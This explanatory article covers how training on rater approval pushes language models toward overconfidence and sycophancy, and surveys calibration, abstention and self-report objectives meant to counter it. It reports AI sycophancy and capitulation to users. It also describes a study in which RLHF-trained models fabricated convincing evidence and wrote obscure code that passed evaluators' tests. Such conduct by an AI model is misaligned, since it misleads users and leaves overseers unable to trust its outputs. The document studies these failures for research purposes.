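# Honesty and calibration training against the pull of rater approval

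## What is approval pressure, and which training objectives are meant to offset it?

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next. After its first round of training, a model only continues documents, so developers train it further to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, much of this further training has relied on raters, who compare the model's answers. The training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they chose.

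Approval pressure is the push that training on ratings gives a model towards whatever raters like, whether or not it is true. This often helps, because raters often like correct answers. But if they also like confidence, or like to hear their own views repeated, the model can end up sounding surer than it should or agreeing with a user who is mistaken. To offset this pressure, researchers have proposed training objectives that reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, saying "I don't know", or admitting an error.

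### How raters' choices become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

Next the developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by 2, it wins about 88% of the time. Training minimises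 −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This formula has no term for truth, so a correct answer earns a high score only to the extent that raters picked correct answers.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the model it started from. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every output, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours text to which the starting model assigned a very low probability.

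Raters can prefer a false answer to an admission of uncertainty. In an invented example, a user asks what year the lighthouse on a small island got electric light. The island's records, which the raters do not have, give 1947. One answer reads, "The lighthouse was electrified in 1931, when the harbour board replaced its oil lamp." The other reads, "I'm not sure. Many lighthouses changed over between the 1920s and the 1950s, but I don't know the date for this one." If seven in ten raters pick the first answer, which is specific and sounds knowledgeable, the Bradley–Terry model scores the false answer ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the other.

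The effect of that lead on the policy depends on β. Lambert derives the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the model began by giving the honest answer 80% of the time and the false one 20%, with no other answers. With β at 0.5, the share of false answers rises to 58%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 88%, which is more lopsided than the raters' own preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms, with the reward model absorbing a bias in the raters' choices and optimisation then amplifying it.

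Whether real raters choose this way is an empirical question, but people who train models are familiar with the failure. Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful as a standard example of over-optimisation. In over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising during training while real quality peaks and then falls. A stronger KL penalty slows this process, but it also slows useful improvements because it applies to both alike.

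Approval pressure can also lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence or the model's own better answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The model's verdict matched the user's 80% of the time. In a related behavior called capitulation, a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects without offering new evidence.

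Sycophancy may have causes other than ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models whose makers had released a checkpoint after every training stage. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each checkpoint, which tested for giving up correct answers under pushback, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. Before any preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

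This result comes from small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) trained with methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it may not carry over to the heavier RLHF that large developers run. It still matters for the remedies, because if a model picks up much of its agreeableness from the example answers in earlier fine-tuning, correcting the ratings would not remove that part. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also summarises a formal analysis which found that RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparison data.

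### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

"Honesty" in this literature covers several properties that can come apart.

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A model that gets 30 of 100 obscure trivia questions right and states 30% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. If another model gets 90 right but claims certainty on every question, it is accurate but overconfident.

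Honesty, in the narrower sense, means that a model's statements match its best internal estimate. Suppose a model internally rates 1931 and 1947 as equally likely dates for an event but writes "certainly 1947". Even if 1947 is correct, the statement is dishonest because it expresses a certainty the model doesn't have. A model that learned the wrong date from a bad encyclopaedia and repeats it with confidence is still honest, because its statement matches its estimate.

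This last property is the hardest to measure, because nobody can read the internal estimate directly. Shah and colleagues take a broad view of what a system "knows", including anything that researchers could predict by training a probe (a small classifier) on the model's internal activations, even if the model cannot put it into words. Most experiments use an easier measure, verbalised confidence, which is the number or phrase that the model writes in its answer, and compare it with whether the answer was right.

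A model can be polite or acknowledge doubt without endorsing a false premise. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that a grader looking only for surface agreement may confuse politeness or doubt with endorsement, and it recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

Calibration is mostly measured with two metrics, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence in an answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers.

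For example, a model might state 90% confidence on five answers and get three right. Its accuracy on those is 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. It then states 40% confidence on five other answers and gets two right, which leaves no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, the three right answers in group A add (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 each and the two wrong ones add 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 1.65. In group B, the two right answers add 0.36 each and the three wrong ones add 0.16 each, for a total of 1.20. The sum over both groups is 2.85, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.285.

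Now keep the same ten answers, five of them right, and change only the confidence that goes with them:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on group A, 40% on group B | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% on group A, 40% on group B | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time gets a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score slightly favours a model that separates its better answers from its worse ones. This is a reason to be wary of any result that reports ECE alone.

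The Brier score is also attractive as a training signal because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on q, so the best choice is q = p. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1.0 gives 0.30.

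Some reasonable-looking scores would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, a model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

### Three kinds of corrective objective

Correctness-only reinforcement learning (usually called RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") leaves raters out on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so flattery earns nothing on these questions.

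Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not reward a model for admitting uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and "I don't know" like a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining earns zero, so the model maximises its expected reward by always guessing. RLVR replaces the raters' preference for confidence with an incentive to bluff, and the corrective objectives have to address both.

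Calibrated-confidence training has the model give a numerical confidence with its answer and scores that number with a proper scoring rule, usually in addition to rewarding correct answers. This requires knowing whether each answer was right. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, two models trained from the same base had nearly the same accuracy, 63.0% with the correctness-only reward and 62.1% with a Brier term added, but their expected calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.03, respectively.

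Abstention training rewards "I don't know" more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. To score responses, the developer needs an answer key and a reliable way to recognise abstentions, and must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Self-report training teaches a model to answer truthfully when asked whether it made an error or broke an instruction. It requires examples where the trainer already knows the truthful answer. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) built such examples from 385 school-level questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. In each example, the assistant gives one of the two answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

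### Correctable defect, or the same judges again?

People who work on these objectives tend to treat the fooling of raters as a training defect that better training can repair. This view has some support. Shah and colleagues name incorrect training inputs as one possible cause of sycophancy, since raters gave more positive feedback to answers that matched their own views. Developers can change these inputs by adding a reward for calibration or, as the same paper suggests, by modeling the raters' biases and correcting for them.

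Honesty training also needs someone to grade honesty. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many proposed safety mechanisms depend on human feedback, and that if each round of feedback pushes towards agreement, more oversight could worsen the problem it was meant to fix. Harder tasks make this worse. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that raters who cannot judge an answer's content, or are too tired to try, may fall back on rules of thumb such as "longer is better". Even developers have not settled how much of this problem better oversight can fix. Shah and colleagues give possibilities ranging from current methods like RLHF being largely sufficient to effective oversight of superhuman systems being impossible.

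That objection is too broad. Damani and colleagues graded trivia answers by matching them against a stored answer key, so raters' preferences didn't affect the grades. Li and colleagues had language models write and check their questions, which could let some errors through, though probably not many on school-level facts. The objection does apply to questions that have no answer key, such as whether a business plan is sound or a summary is fair, and people ask assistants many of these. For such questions, the developer can either hope that habits learned on checkable questions carry over or let raters decide what counts as right.

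Under the second option, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the raters' marks instead of the truth. In the lighthouse example, suppose that the 1931 answer has a 10% chance of being true but that raters would mark it correct 70% of the time. The model's average Brier penalty would be 0.57 if it stated an honest 10% and 0.21 if it stated 70%. Training would push the model towards 70%, and it would look perfectly calibrated when judged by the raters' marks.

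## Do raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of uncertainty?

The lighthouse example assumed that seven in ten raters would pick the false date over the honest "I'm not sure". Experiments with real people give some support to that assumption, mainly when the alternative to a wrong answer is no answer. In other experiments, people made good use of hedges, provided the hedged answers were actually wrong.

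The judges in these experiments are paid annotators, reward models, or users, and a finding about one doesn't automatically hold for the others. Annotators make the comparisons that RLHF starts from, and the reward model turns those comparisons into scores. Users read an answer and then accept it, check it, or decide whether to come back. Their preferences affect training only if annotators share them or the developer also trains on user feedback.

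### Wrong answers against refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closest to testing the question directly. They had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct. Others were hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The researchers produced these by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a false counterpart to each verified answer. The rest were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question."

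A fifth of the participants saw no refusals. The others saw either two or four among their 18 answers. For half of those who saw refusals, each one came with a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of every answer except the refusals.

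People were most satisfied with correct answers, followed by hallucinations and then refusals. This order held in all four groups that saw refusals, even though participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers.

The meaning of this preference depends on how well raters recognized the hallucinations. Definite answers, half of which were false, averaged 3.50 for accuracy on a five-point scale, and the true ones scored about 0.8 higher than the false ones. The hallucinations therefore averaged roughly 3.1, slightly above the midpoint. Most raters probably thought the false answers might be right and preferred them to no answer, rather than knowingly choosing a falsehood over honesty.

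Raters liked hallucinations a good deal better than refusals. The averages imply that a hallucination scored about 3.0 for satisfaction, while a bare refusal scored 1.23 when refusals were rare. Explaining a rare refusal raised its score to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, an explanation raised the score only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" is a rather poor admission of uncertainty. The reader can't tell whether the system lacks the knowledge or has a rule against discussing the topic, and learns nothing about the answer. The honest lighthouse answer gave a range of decades. Nahar and colleagues did not test partial answers like that. Their refusals with explanations are a closer match, but raters still scored those about one point below the hallucinations.

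At the end of the session, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, competent and useful and whether they intended to use it in the future. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups, which does not fit the idea that honest systems lose their users. People disliked the individual refusals but thought no worse of the system that produced them. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

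The refusing systems also had a disadvantage that a well-trained model would not have, because refusing did not make their remaining answers more reliable. In every group, half of the definite answers were false, so people who saw four refusals also saw seven correct answers and seven hallucinations. Participants gave the refusing systems' definite answers no extra credit for accuracy, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically recognise caution as discernment. But these systems' refusals showed no discernment, and a model that abstained mostly where it would have been wrong might earn more credit.

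For RLHF, ratings of single answers matter more than the overall judgment of the system, because annotators judge answers one prompt at a time. Nahar and colleagues make this connection and add that a rater may suspect an answer is wrong and still prefer it to a refusal.

This is an inference from separate ratings, since no participant saw a hallucination and a refusal in reply to the same question. A side-by-side comparison could give a different result, because an admission of uncertainty might make a rater question the confident answer next to it.

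The choice of raters may matter too. Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, which is how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. People one standard deviation above the average on this trait rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at spotting hallucinations. The gap between their accuracy ratings for true and false answers was 0.72, compared with 0.93 for people one standard deviation below the average. If annotators vary in the same way, those who most dislike abstention are also somewhat worse at recognizing false answers.

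### How annotators and a reward model treated hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

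Annotators also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, choosing them 9% more often. Phrases like "I'm 100% certain" were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). But annotators chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones.

The differences are small, and they may partly reflect quality rather than style, because hedged answers tend to be worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models of that time multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If the preference datasets followed a similar pattern, an annotator who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often. The preference comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed, so it can't separate a dislike of hedging from a preference for correct answers.

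The reward model's penalty was much steeper. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly released reward model from OpenAssistant, trained on these same datasets, on questions about capital cities paired with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that the plain one would win 99.7% of the time. The annotators' choices were far less one-sided. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different texts and a reply that breaks off before the answer is an odd thing to score. Still, it suggests how a mild preference against hedging in the data could become a severe penalty in the score used in training.

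A policy optimized for this score would drop both hedges and emphasis and state everything plainly. It would then sound certain to users even if it never claimed to be. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of replies to obscure questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones nearly as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

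### Hedges and people who have to rely on the answer

The same researchers then turned the task into a game scored in points. Over 50 rounds, players saw complete answers from an AI agent named Marvin and got feedback after each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero.

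In one version, Marvin was emphatic when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time on questions that few of them could have answered alone.

In two other versions, the first 20 rounds included five answers with misleading wording. When Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers, players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% later, although its wording was accurate from then on. When it hedged five right answers instead, players fell to 66% and then recovered to 98%, so only the early overconfidence did lasting damage. The groups were small, with 25 people each, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out spammers, which probably raised the scores somewhat.

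Marvin's players had a reason to welcome a hedge because it could save them a point. Nahar's participants received a fee for taking part and had no further use for the answers. An annotator who chooses between answers to someone else's question is in much the same position. The difference in stakes may explain why hedges looked valuable in Marvin's experiment and refusals looked unpopular in Nahar's, but neither team varied the stakes to test this.

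Marvin's hedges were also unrealistically well placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges that a model could produce by itself. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could see a target pattern told an AI model which pieces to place. The person could not see the model's board and had to judge from its messages whether it had picked the right piece. The model picked the right piece on only about 36% of the turns studied.

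The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to read these exchanges as if they were the instructing player and say what they would do about each placement. Each person saw one version of the model's messages.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
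| The description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements about equally often. A precise description already helped, because readers could compare it with the instruction they were supposed to have given. Raters in the lighthouse example had nothing to compare the date with, so extra detail would only have made the false answer sound better informed.

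The researchers used the answer key to add hedges only to wrong turns, marking about half of the errors. On those turns, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge added. Acceptance of right placements fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The model's own hedges did much less. The researchers asked the model how likely each available piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were widely spread. On wrong placements with a hedge, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but the difference was not significant with about 42 people in each group. On right placements hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. On wrong placements without a hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

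Of these hedges, 29 landed on wrong turns and 13 on right ones, so 69% marked a real error. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the placements were wrong. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how a better-calibrated model would fare. It does suggest that hedged wording is of little use without calibration, and a training objective that simply rewarded cautious phrases could produce uncalibrated hedges.

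Participants in this study reported what they would do, and their choices did not affect the game. The main results also concern reliance, which is different from approval. The perfectly placed hedges improved people's decisions but lowered ratings of the model's apparent confidence from 86 to 59 out of 100. In an exploratory analysis, Nahar and colleagues found that people tended to be more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident. An annotator could therefore prefer an answer without a hedge, even when the hedge would help a user decide.

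Other studies also found that hedges can make people more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges like the one in the title lowered people's confidence in the system and their reliance on it. UC Irvine (2025) reported that uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge how accurate an answer is. General disclaimers seem to do less, since a warning that accompanies every answer can't help users pick out the incorrect ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe that users often accept incorrect answers even though the major platforms warn that their systems make mistakes.

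### Does apt uncertainty earn more trust?

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xu, Song and Lee found that appropriately expressed uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance. If so, training for rater approval would at least partly push a model in the same direction as calibration training.

Xu and colleagues simulated a language model that helped 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, and varied how much uncertainty it expressed. Players trusted the model more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty. This held "regardless of accuracy", whereas a calibrated model would express more uncertainty when it was more likely to be wrong.

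Ratings from people like these users could train a model to sound moderately unsure about everything. However, Xu and colleagues also report qualitative findings that users noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy, so the ratings may not reflect everything users noticed.

In Wu and colleagues' own experiment, 304 people stated how strongly they believed a claim, read an AI response to it, and stated their belief again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone moved beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but got fewer people to change sides, and people were more likely to go against the AI when it expressed low confidence. A mild hedge may therefore make an answer more persuasive. This helps when the answer is right, but a model that learned the tone from ratings could use it for wrong answers too.

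### Advice that takes the user's side

Raters may also like agreement, though the best evidence is about users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or disapproving.

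People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. The replies also made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by about 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

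Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking users may be an unreliable way to measure a model's honesty. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their ratings of it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit agreement. The researchers varied whether the model took the user's side, which is separate from how certain it sounded, so the results cannot settle whether people prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of uncertainty.

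The findings apply less clearly to paid annotators, who usually have no personal stake in the prompts they judge. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in the imagined conflicts, which are closer to an annotator's situation than the live chats are. This suggests the preference does not depend on people's own behaviour being discussed, although the instructions asked participants to put themselves in the other person's place.

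Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for immediate user satisfaction has likely already pushed models towards appeasement. On forum posts where the community had ruled against the poster, the 11 models they tested affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average. This shows that the behaviour is common, but it doesn't identify the cause, and the team did not train a model on the ratings it collected. In the small open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy predated preference training.

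## What does training on approval do to calibration and honesty?

Even a mild preference against hedges, like the one Zhou and colleagues found, can change a model a great deal, depending on how hard the training pushes towards high scores and whether the highest-scoring answers are true.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. It defines sycophancy as how often a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, averaged over all prompts in which the user states or implies one. Errors that the model would make without any hint of the user's view don't count.

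The analysis starts from the formula in Lambert's derivation, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity. The formulas below keep the earlier convention, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.) Let p be the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

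p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model almost always corrected the user before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement for training to amplify. When optimisation is weak, the comparison depends on which group has the higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate m₁ and reverse the result.

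In an invented example, a user with a cold asks how long antibiotics will take to clear it up, although antibiotics don't work against colds. Before training, the model accepts the premise in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Every correction earns a reward of 0.5. Of the answers that accept the premise, 90% earn 0, and the other 10%, which are especially kind and well written, earn 3. Accepting the premise therefore earns an average of 0.3, less than correcting it.

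| β | Agreement after training | Penalty needed to prevent a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (weak optimisation) | 19.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 (strong optimisation) | 79.1% | 1.36 |

Weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement, as the average rewards would suggest, but strong optimisation roughly quadruples it. The kind, well-written and false answer rises from 2% of the model's output before training to 77% after strong optimisation.

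The last column gives the correction that Shapira and colleagues propose. They look for the model closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, considering only models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.91 and m₀ is 1.65, so λ is 0.57 and agreement returns to exactly 20%.

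The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it does not change how those answers rank against each other. In the example with β at 1, the appealing version still grows from 10% to 69% of the agreeing answers. The corrected model would mislead this user no more often than before, but more of its misleading answers would be the appealing version.

To use the correction, a developer would also have to know which prompts contain a false belief, because penalizing all agreement would punish the model for confirming a user's correct claims. That is feasible with an answer key but much harder for a question about a business plan. Shapira and colleagues add that any automatic detector of agreement makes mistakes, which a model trained against it may learn to exploit. They have not trained a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy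 by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers. Even if the correction works, it only holds sycophancy at its starting level, so any sycophancy the model picked up before preference training would remain.

### How often the reward favours the user's mistake

The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds of those choices, rather than how often agreement wins, determine which group has the higher average reward. Suppose ten agreeing answers each face the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so the correction has the higher average reward. A survey showing that raters usually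 prefer agreement would therefore not be enough to predict what RLHF does.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent annotators.

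Researchers measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

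On the remaining majority of prompts, the reward models favoured the truth. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, which matches their theory. Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and less on others, and an average over all questions could hide both changes.

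### Answers that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its answer. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

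For the reading task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two reward models in turn, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because their evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

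The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
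| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

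The figures in the table are not a usable estimate of what competently run RLHF does. At most, they show how badly people can judge once a model has learned to exploit a faulty reward. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept, in their article for ICLR Blogposts, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

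### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Early findings on calibration concern token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. After a large model's first round of training, these are often well calibrated on factual questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally made them less well calibrated in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

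This can happen even if raters don't prefer confident answers, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer, however likely that answer is to be right. Suppose a model gives 1947 a probability of 60% and 1931 a probability of 40%, and these are the answers' true chances of being right. If the reward model scores 1947 one point higher, training with β at 0.25 raises the probability of 1947 to 99%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the date.

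Tian and colleagues then asked whether models could still report their uncertainty in words. Most of the models they tested did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as an estimate of the model's confidence. They compared this with the probability the model stated when asked, either for a single guess or for the best of four guesses it had to list. The table gives the expected calibration error on 1,000 science exam questions.

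| Model | Share of sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for a number with a single guess helped only a little here and made both Claude models worse. Asking for four guesses helped every model, perhaps because listing alternatives made the first guess look less certain. Nobody had trained the models to do this, so they still had some usable information about their own uncertainty after RLHF.

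With four guesses, the method still left calibration errors ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4 to 0.37 for Claude 1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Lower ECE also did not always mean more useful confidence. On trivia questions, asking Claude 1 for a number reduced its ECE from 0.074 to 0.049, but its Brier score (computed after rescaling the confidences) rose from 0.117 to 0.160. The stated numbers were closer to its accuracy on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

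Later work cast doubt on stated confidence as a way around the problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares models' stated confidence before and after RLHF, and reports consistent overconfidence afterwards on five datasets. It identifies the reward models as a likely cause. When the researchers attached a high or a low confidence score to the same answer, every reward model they tested favoured the high score, though some did so much more strongly than others. A policy trained on such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence without improving its answer.

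This doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared two ways of reading confidence from models already trained with RLHF. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than sampled confidence and still be worse than it was before that training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews this later literature and describes a further explanation, preference collapse, in which a model optimised for one preferred answer neglects alternatives that might also be correct and so becomes more confident.

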